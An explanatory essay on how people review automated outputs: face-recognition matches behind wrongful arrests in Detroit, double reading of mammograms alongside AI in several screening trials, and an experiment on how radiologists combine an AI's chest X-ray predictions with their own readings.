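Face-recognition systems often show the analyst other information alongside the faces. In an experiment published in *Behavioral Sciences*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether this information affects people's judgments. Their 149 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional examiners. Each did two simulated searches, comparing a picture of a culprit with three candidates whom the software had supposedly found. All the candidates were presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like the culprit.

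In one search, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how similar each face was to the culprit's from 1 to 7. The same faces averaged 4.2 with the highest score, 3.6 with the middle one and 3.2 with the lowest. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 35% chose the candidate with the highest score, 32% the one with the middle score and 34% the one with the lowest.

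In the other search, each candidate came with random background information. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the background had a small and uncertain effect on similarity ratings but a large effect on picks. Of the 84 people who picked a candidate, 51% chose the man with similar convictions, compared with 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the Coast Guard veteran. The prisoner could not have committed the crime, so some participants were probably not reading closely. Most also did badly on a memory check about the candidates.

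Stewart and Kukucka conclude that confidence scores and background information both impeded identification. For the scores, that conclusion is stronger than their results support, because the scores changed how alike the faces seemed but not whom people accused. The experiment also can't show whether background information has more influence than a score, because the scores always accompanied White faces, the background information always accompanied Black faces, and most participants were White.

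There is some evidence that a machine's ranking can change professionals' decisions. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners declared a match with the top print more often, whether or not it was the right one.

The experiment's most worrying result may be how many participants picked anyone. Three quarters did in the search with scores and 57% did in the search with background, and all of them were wrong. Unlike a police lineup, a list of search results contains no fillers (people known to be innocent) to expose such errors, so any choice gives the police a suspect.

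### The dispute over Woodruff's lineup

The police department defended its software and blamed how a detective had handled the photo lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The lineup was open to criticism, partly because Oliver knew who the suspect was and stayed in the room.

The ACLU argued in its brief that the problem had begun earlier. The software had put forward Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the video, and an officer had then chosen five fillers by hand, who "necessarily" looked less like her. The real culprit's photo wasn't among the six, so the driver was choosing between one good likeness and five worse ones. The ACLU concluded that his pick was too unreliable to justify an arrest. It cited the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness in the Williams case, who had similarly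 pointed out that the software chose Williams from millions of photographs, while the fillers came from a collection the police had saved.

"Necessarily" is too strong, since an officer might happen to choose a filler who looks even more like the culprit. But five hand-picked faces are unlikely to resemble the culprit as closely as the best match from a very large database, and better conduct in the room would not have changed that. The police chief, James White, had acknowledged the risk in August 2023, when he said that presenting the person who looks most like the suspect can taint a lineup.

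In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit. Woodruff had to show that Oliver lacked probable cause, or had obtained the warrant by knowingly or recklessly misleading the magistrate. Levy found that Woodruff had shown neither, and had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to keep investigating. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" and indicated that she found the ACLU's arguments compelling. She did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's side had told the court it was not adopting that argument. She added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since officers had no warning from earlier cases against relying on face recognition in this way. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, according to Woodruff's lawyer, an appeal was planned.

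### Detroit's new rules

Williams and the city settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and review its past face-recognition cases, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. It also accepted new rules that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce for four years. The rules are attached to the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

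Several of the rules would have prevented the contractor's identification. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup. The officer who runs a photo lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that the police used face recognition.

The rules also forbid putting a photograph from a face search in the lineup. That rule would have made little difference to Williams or Woodruff, because in both cases the police used a different photograph of the person the search had found, who presumably still looked like the culprit.

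Another rule may make the lookalike problem worse. Officers must avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, including other faces from a search. That makes sense for most suspects, but if the software found a lookalike, that person will probably resemble the culprit more than the fillers do.

The strongest protection is therefore to require other evidence. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence connects the suspect to the crime, and a face match alone does not count. After the lineup, the police may not arrest anyone or ask for a warrant based only on a match and a lineup pick.

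Suppose a match leaves a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty. A witness's pick with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that only to 33%. If phone records also place the suspect at the scene, and such records are ten times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, the chance rises to 83%. Most of the increase comes from the phone records, which can add this much because a phone's location has nothing to do with its owner's face. A colleague who thought he recognized the suspect in the same video would provide much weaker evidence.

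### Two people looking at the same match

Detroit also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to sign off on every match. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a similar rule for systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Users may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the searches most likely to end in an arrest.

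The Act originally set this rule to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the obligations for this class of system until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on the rule should check which date is in force.

Two people who compare the same two photographs aren't fully independent, even if they work in separate rooms. The second person can catch a mistake the first made because he rushed or is bad at comparing faces, and examiners vary widely in skill. But if the match is wrong because two people look alike in a blurry picture, the same resemblance can mislead both reviewers.

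If each reviewer approves 95% of correct matches and 30% of wrong ones, one approval has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both approve only 9% of wrong matches, and their two approvals together have a ratio of about 10. But if the second reviewer approves 80% of the wrong matches that the first approved, both approve 24% of wrong matches. The ratio is then only 3.8, so the second approval adds very little evidence.

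Much also depends on whether the reviewers really work separately. In Woodruff's case three people approved the match, but the second and third were reviewing a choice already made, and Detroit's new rules still have the first examiner take a finished lead to the others. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the second person not know what the first decided, and that neither see the software's scores or ranking before recording a judgment. They also suggest adding known innocent people to the candidate list, such as someone who died before the crime. If both reviewers chose that person, the police would learn that two reviewers can make the same mistake, and over many searches they could count how often this happens.

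## The second reader of a mammogram

For decades, breast screening has relied on two readers, usually radiologists, to examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend this practice. If neither reader sees anything suspicious, she gets the all-clear. If they disagree, some centers ask a third reader to decide (arbitration), and others have two or more readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus. Some programs instead recall every woman flagged by at least one reader.

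Doctors eventually find out about many screening mistakes, whereas police may never learn that a face match was wrong. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer. If both readers miss a tumor, it may cause symptoms before the woman's next screening, and doctors then record it as an interval cancer. Researchers can therefore count how often the second reader caught a cancer that the first had missed, and how often they agreed with a false alarm.

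### Seeing the first reader's decision

Screening programs differ on whether the second reader knows what the first decided. In the UK, the second reader may or may not know, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026).

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blind and unblinded second reading using records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if blind and 74.7% if the first decision was visible. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second reader asked for a recall 2.3% of the time whether blind or not. Perhaps this is because first readers call about nineteen mammograms in twenty normal, so a second reader learns little from seeing that decision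 but has reason to look harder after a recall.

The extra agreement matters in practice because two votes for recall bypass arbitration at many English centers. A second reader who goes along with a false alarm therefore also prevents a third person from catching it. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision, and 20.6% where the second reader could see it. The share of all women found to have cancer was almost the same, at 0.88% and 0.86%. Some of the difference in recalls must have another cause, because the first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind.

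A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarized by Cooper and colleagues, found a larger effect. Screening caught 83% of cancers when second readers were blind to the first reader's decision, compared with 76% when they could see it. With blinding, interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 2.9% to 3.3%. One vote was enough for a recall in that program, so the extra recalls suggest that second readers were more reluctant to recall a woman when they knew the first reader had passed her. The English data show no such reluctance, possibly because an English reader who contradicts a colleague only sends the case to arbitration, while a Dutch reader can recall the woman for tests alone.

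### What two blind readers still share

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) shows how much dependence remains after blinding. It covers 99,013 screenings from the same Dutch region in which neither radiologist knew the other's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more. A check of notes by the staff who took the X-rays added 6, and 162 interval cancers appeared over the next two years. The second readers therefore caught about a third of the 250 cancers that the first readers missed.

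The first readers had found 71% of all the cancers. If the second readers were equally skilled and their misses were independent, they should have caught about 178 of the 250, more than twice as many as they did.

Part of the shortfall arises because both radiologists read the same mammograms. Some of the 162 tumors were probably invisible on the images, or grew afterwards, and no number of readers would have found them. Others may have left a faint sign that both radiologists had learned to overlook. We can't tell from the counts how many tumors were in each group. The radiologists also weren't fully blinded, since they could see whether the person who took the X-rays would have recalled the woman.

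A second "normal" still had some value. The second readers agreed with 99.4% of the first readers' correct "normal" decisions and 67% of the wrong ones, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Missed cancers fell from 2.6 per 1,000 women whom the first reader called normal to 1.8 per 1,000 whom both readers called normal. The second readings also led to 530 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer.

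### Three ways to add an AI

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) distinguishes three ways to use AI in screening. The AI can replace one of the two readers, sort the mammograms before anyone reads them, or advise a radiologist during the reading.

Using AI to replace one of the two radiologists does the least harm to independence. If the radiologist and the AI read the mammogram separately, neither reading can influence the other. They still use the same images, but they may have fewer blind spots in common than two radiologists do.

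A sorter usually sends mammograms it rates as high-risk to two readers and the rest to one. A radiologist who knows that a case came from the high-risk pile therefore knows how the AI rated it, even if no marks appear on the image. The share of cancers in the pile also affects how radiologists read. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, the radiologists caught 81% of the cancers without AI and raised false alarms for 33% of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, the original readers of the same images had caught 61% of the cancers and recalled 2% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it.

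Radiologists are most exposed to an AI's influence when it marks suspicious spots during the reading, because they see its answer while they are still making up their minds.

### ScreenTrustCAD: the AI as a separate reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's decisions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. This design let Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues work out what each combination of readers would have found (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023).

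| Initial readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

In the trial's main result (rows one and two), one radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, with slightly fewer recalls. The radiologist and the AI also found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, with 695 more recalls (rows two and three). Adding the AI to two radiologists increased the number of cancers found by 19, with only 87 more recalls.

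But the row for the AI alone still reflects human decisions. The radiologists in the consensus discussions rejected 2,301 of the AI's 3,162 flags, using the women's medical histories as well as the images. Without them, the AI would have recalled almost four times as many women. They may also have rejected some real cancers, but the trial can't yet show how many, because women who weren't recalled had no biopsy.

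AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a follow-up analysis that breaks the discussions down by who had raised the flag. The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. That works out to about 5 cancers found per 1,000 flags from a lone radiologist and 10 per 1,000 from the AI. The radiologists thus gave less credit to the AI's flags, even though those flags led them to find more cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing nudged the radiologists towards "normal," which would mean that exposure to human opinions weakened the check on the AI.

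In the same figures, the yield rose from 5 to 14 cancers per 1,000 flags if a second radiologist had also flagged the mammogram, and to 97 if the AI had flagged it instead. The smaller numbers are based on only a few cancers, and part of the gap arises because the AI flags mammograms more selectively. Still, the figures suggest that two radiologists often raise the same false alarms, and that an AI's agreement with a radiologist can be stronger evidence of cancer than a second radiologist's.

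### When people overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when arbitrators must choose between a person's reading and an AI's. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers, replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. The women's later records showed who developed cancer over the next 39 months.

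Between them, the first reader and the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening. For two human readers, the figures were 15% and 13%. After arbitration, most of the advantage was gone, and the figures with the AI fell to 9% and 8%.

Comparing the rates before and after arbitration shows how well the arbitrators told real cancers from false alarms. They kept 93% of the flags on cancers that screening had found at the time and 27% of those on women without cancer. But they kept only 27% of the flags on future interval cancers and 24% of those on cancers found at the next screening. For these early cancers, the arbitrators' approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The 93% also overstates their skill, because the cancers that screening had found were by definition ones that human readers could see.

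The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had or later developed cancer, but they were not always ignoring good advice. Experts had recorded where the tumor was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to doubt the AI's mark.

The arbitrators could also compare many of the mammograms with older ones of the same woman. This evidence is valuable if the AI doesn't use it. In another NHS study from March 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional look. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, and they dismissed more than half of the flags after checking earlier images. But older images can also mislead, because a mark that has looked the same for years is usually,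 but not always, harmless. In the study by Warren and colleagues, older images were available for 75% of the cancers that arbitrators wrongly dismissed, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases.

The AI also misses some cancers that human readers find. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, one reader and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

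### MASAI and PRAIM: sorting and advice

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI both sorted mammograms and advised the radiologists reading them. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists looked at each image first without the AI's marks and then with them. A randomly chosen half of the women had ordinary double reading instead, in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

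Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, analyzed the trial's 105,934 women. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews their results and the trial's final analysis. With the AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, though chance could explain the difference. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and healthy women were equally likely to be correctly cleared in both groups.

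The trial removed the second radiologist from the low-risk mammograms and, at the same time, gave the remaining one an AI's marks. The marks may have made up for cancers that the second radiologist would have caught, so we can't conclude from the trial that the second radiologist had been adding nothing.

PRAIM, a German study, tested an AI that radiologists could choose to use for each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Of the 463,094 women, 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI. The AI labeled some mammograms as normal before the radiologist opened them. For a few others, a "safety net" alert appeared if the radiologist recorded "normal" but the AI had rated the image highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the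 radiologist to reconsider.

With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.7% of women; without it, they found 5.7 per 1,000 and recalled 3.8%. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who the readers were and what the AI predicted, but adjustment protects against such differences less well than random assignment does.

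The safety net protects the radiologist's independence better than the "normal" labels do. The radiologist records a judgment of the image before an alert appears, so researchers can compare that judgment with the final decision. The alert appeared for 3,959 mammograms, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A "normal" label appears before the radiologist has recorded a judgment, so nobody can tell whether a radiologist who agrees with it would have judged the image normal without it.

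### What a higher detection rate leaves open

In all three studies, more cancers were found with AI than without it, but this doesn't show that the people using the AI added anything to it. If radiologists working alone catch 70% of cancers and an AI catches 80%, radiologists who copied the AI would also catch 80%. A trial comparing them with unaided colleagues would show a large improvement.

To find out what people add, researchers must compare the human-AI team with the AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD allows part of this comparison because the AI's separate decisions are on record, but the published results of MASAI don't allow it. Kristina Lång, a MASAI researcher, told AuntMinnieEurope in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is now running the same AI on the mammograms from the group without AI support, to learn how AI support changes the way radiologists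 read.

People who reject an AI's false alarms can add a great deal without finding any extra cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, the consensus discussions could only lower the number of cancers found, but they spared thousands of women unnecessary tests.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence that an AI can mislead radiologists is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that the researchers had chosen but that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

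| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreeing with the suggestion (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.99 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.08 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.51 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When the suggestion was right, a radiologist who rated the image correctly agreed with it. When the suggestion was wrong, 19.8% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings were correct, so at most 80.2% matched the suggestion. These radiologists may therefore have agreed with wrong suggestions as often as with right ones, in which case their agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists did better, but their agreement may have been no stronger evidence than that of the second readers in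 the Dutch program.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice, or at least can't measure it. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped. Choosing a neighboring category also counted as an error, even where it would have made little difference to the patient. Finally, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and a real AI that made so many obvious mistakes would soon lose its users' trust. Rarer errors might be harder to catch because nobody expects them.

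Later studies with real AI systems found smaller or more mixed effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless blood vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of ratings, down from 63%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so a larger study is needed to test whether very experienced readers are really unaffected.

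AI advice can also make radiologists less suspicious than they should be. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the 758 mammograms again six weeks later, this time with the AI's scores and marks. False alarms fell from 124 to 53, but the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without the AI and found only 16 they had missed before. Nearly all the changes to individual readings were from "suspicious" to "normal." The researchers had set the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged mammograms sparingly. This led the radiologists to flag fewer as well, even though half the women in this set had cancer.

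In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked whether radiologists defer more to an AI than to a colleague. Four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms, each with marks from a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

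Sossavi and colleagues infer that radiologists examine an AI's opinions more closely. But an AI's mistakes may also be easier for a person to spot. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign lumps. Even across both kinds of first reader, the second readers accepted 96% of correct "suspicious" readings and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

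In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees rated 112 examinations, then reconsidered their ratings four weeks later with an AI's output beside them. They changed 9.7% of their ratings and recognized 82% of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, up from 72%. But nobody reconsidered the images without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Isolating the AI's effect requires readings of comparable cases with and without the AI, such as those a larger experiment collected from 227 radiologists.

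## 227 radiologists who read X-rays with and without an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists diagnose better when they also receive an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI makes its prediction from the same X-ray the radiologist reads, but the history is evidence the AI never uses.

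The researchers showed 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. Each X-ray appeared alone, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results, although some notes were a single word, such as "trauma." For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought the patient was to have it.

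The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on about 224,000 X-rays, so the experiment can't show how radiologists compare with current AI systems. It is more useful as evidence of how people combine an AI's prediction with their own reading.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget what they had seen. The break seems to have worked, because AI predictions from an earlier session no longer shifted their readings toward those predictions. The last 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers therefore had both unaided and assisted judgments of the same X-rays from the 68 radiologists in the last two groups.

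The researchers scored the readings against those of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, who read all 324 cases with each patient's history. A patient counted as having a finding if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or the space between the lungs.

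### A better reader that didn't help

Given one patient with a finding and one without it, the AI gave the patient with the finding a higher probability 85% of the time. By this measure, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have matched the specialists better by copying it.

The table shows what happened when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions. Distances are in percentage points, so a radiologist who gives a 30% probability to a finding that the specialists judged present is 70 points from their verdict.

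| Information beyond the X-ray | Average distance from the AI's prediction | Average distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| AI's prediction | 4.0 lower | 0.3 higher |
| Clinical history | 0.1 lower | 0.9 lower |

The radiologists clearly paid attention to the AI, since their answers moved toward it by almost a fifth of the original distance, but their answers came no closer to the specialists'. The increase of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an average improvement of much more than half a point. Clinical history brought their answers closer to the specialists' by about 4% of the original distance. Seeing the AI's prediction also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

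The average effect was nearly zero because the AI's predictions improved some readings and worsened others. They improved readings when the AI was confident that a finding was absent (a predicted probability below 20%) and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves and hurt those who had already been confident that the finding was absent.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same data using 15 findings instead of two and converted each probability to a yes or no. The radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. The AI may help slightly on this broader measure, but far less than one might expect given that it outperforms most of the radiologists.

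The radiologists' judgments contained evidence that the AI's predictions lacked. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, the radiologists' unaided probabilities were higher for patients who had the finding than for those who didn't. Agarwal and colleagues also used a statistical formula to combine the AI's prediction with the probability a radiologist had given after reading the X-ray and the patient's history without the AI. The formula ranked patients correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The radiologists lost much of the value of their evidence when they, rather than the formula, combined it with the AI's prediction.

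### Counting the same X-ray twice

Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds rise to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. The radiologist then learns that an AI has rated pneumonia as likely, and knows that the AI does this four times as often for patients with pneumonia as for those without it.

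If the two signals are conditionally independent, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, it gives the radiologist no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 31%, because raising it would count the shadow twice.

In practice, the overlap is partial because an AI and a radiologist can notice different things in the same image. To combine the two judgments correctly, the radiologist has to consider how surprising the AI's prediction is given what is already visible in the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists behave as if there were no overlap, an error they call signal dependence neglect. The overlap in their data was considerable. Even among patients who all had a finding, or all lacked it, the probabilities radiologists gave without the AI tended to be higher when the AI's were higher.

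The second error is that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of the automation bias described earlier. They estimate both errors with an equation for the odds that a radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction:

log(reported odds) = 0.88 × log(odds from own reading) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

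Someone who perfectly combined their own reading with the AI's would give each term a weight of 1 and use a likelihood ratio that accounted for the overlap between the two readings. The radiologists' answers best fit a ratio that ignored this overlap.

The two errors have opposite effects, but they don't cancel out. With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would raise their estimate from 31% to 41%. That is too low if the AI's prediction was new evidence, in which case the right answer is 64%, and too high if the prediction was based on the same shadow.

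Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its predictions made some readings worse. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changed their decision, it would also have changed the decision of someone who combined the evidence perfectly, so seeing the prediction could only help. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

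When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, although perfect reasoners would have lowered theirs. For example, if 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one X-ray a probability of 30%, a person who hasn't seen the X-ray should become more suspicious. But a radiologist who sees a large, obvious shadow, of a kind that the AI usually gives 80% when the finding is real, should treat the 30% as a reason for doubt.

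The researchers sorted the readings by how informative the AI's prediction would seem to someone who ignored the overlap, compared with how informative it was to a radiologist who had already seen the X-ray.

| The AI's prediction, if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and looks no stronger than it is | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
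| Points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

The AI helped a great deal in the first group and did moderate harm in the other two, which together were three times as large as the first. Weighted by group size, the changes average about +0.2 points, close to the average effect in the whole experiment.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists discount the AI. The researchers repeated their estimates after correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities for over- and underconfidence. The model with double counting still fit better than the alternatives, but the weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell to 0.64. Some of the apparent discounting of the AI may therefore reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The researchers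 registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

### What only the radiologist knows

A patient's history can add evidence that a second look at the same shadow can't. Suppose a persistent cough is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, and the radiologist who has reached 31% reads in the notes that the patient has one. The probability of pneumonia rises to 64%, and this time the increase is justified because the X-ray doesn't show the cough.

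Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example. A cloudy area in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, which can look alike on the image. A cough makes pus from an infection more likely, while the lack of a cough makes blood, and therefore cancer, more of a concern.

Information that the AI lacks is the most dependable source of a reviewer's value, because the reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI at reading images. In this experiment, the AI lacked the patient's history mainly for practical reasons. Hospitals hold the notes, but someone has to check them by hand for personal details before researchers can train an algorithm on them. If a later AI can read the whole patient record, a radiologist who consults the same record will again have the same evidence as the AI, and will need a new source, such as a conversation with the patient.

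### When the standard is other people's opinion

The specialists' verdict may be wrong. Breast-screening researchers can wait to see which women develop cancer, but most chest findings have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for instance, only through imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a better test exists, they tend to order it for patients they already suspect have the condition, so the results don't cover the other patients.

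Judging accuracy against specialists' opinions may favor human readers. If radiologists and specialists overlook the same faint sign, an AI that detects it is marked wrong, and so is a radiologist who follows its prediction. The experiment would then underestimate both the AI's accuracy and the benefit of seeing its predictions. The specialists had also read the clinical history, so their opinions may favor radiologists who had read it too.

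The AI's ranking depends on whose readings are used as the standard. Judged against the five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of radiologists. The researchers also replaced the specialists with the other radiologists in the experiment, using the average of their readings without the AI. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 43% of radiologists when the judges had seen the patient's history, and 48% when they had seen only the X-ray. The claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists therefore assumes that the five specialists are better judges than the participants, which is reasonable given the specialists' experience.

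The benefit of clinical history depended even more on who the judges were. It grew to 1.4 points when the judges were participants who had seen the history, and disappeared when the judges had seen only the X-ray. The history may have brought radiologists closer to the truth in ways that judges without it couldn't recognize, or people who read the same notes may tend to agree. The results are consistent with both explanations. The benefit was also too small to distinguish from chance in the cases where the specialists' verdict was clearest.

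The researchers defend their standard by arguing that patients would probably benefit from diagnoses closer to the combined opinion of several experts. They also show that their main conclusions about the AI hold under several other standards. The AI's predictions didn't bring radiologists closer to any of these standards by more than 0.6 points on average. But every alternative is also made of radiologists' opinions, so none can reveal an error that all radiologists share.

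Such a blind spot less convincingly explains the harm done by uncertain predictions. The specialists would have to be wrong mainly where the AI gave middling probabilities. They could be, since those X-rays may be hard for everyone, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers kept only cases where the specialists clearly favored one answer.

### Dividing the cases

Given these results, Agarwal and colleagues ask who should decide each case once the AI has made its prediction. They compare the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assume the AI costs nothing to run and a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient.

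Having a radiologist read the X-ray with the AI's prediction is rarely the best option. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. Seeing it didn't save them time either. The researchers would therefore send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

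The number of cases that should go to a radiologist depends on the cost of missing a diagnosis. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without the AI. The division that minimizes costly errors also saves about $4.90 per patient in reading time compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist.

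If radiologists instead combined the evidence perfectly, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would grow rapidly once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would never reach a different decision in those cases.

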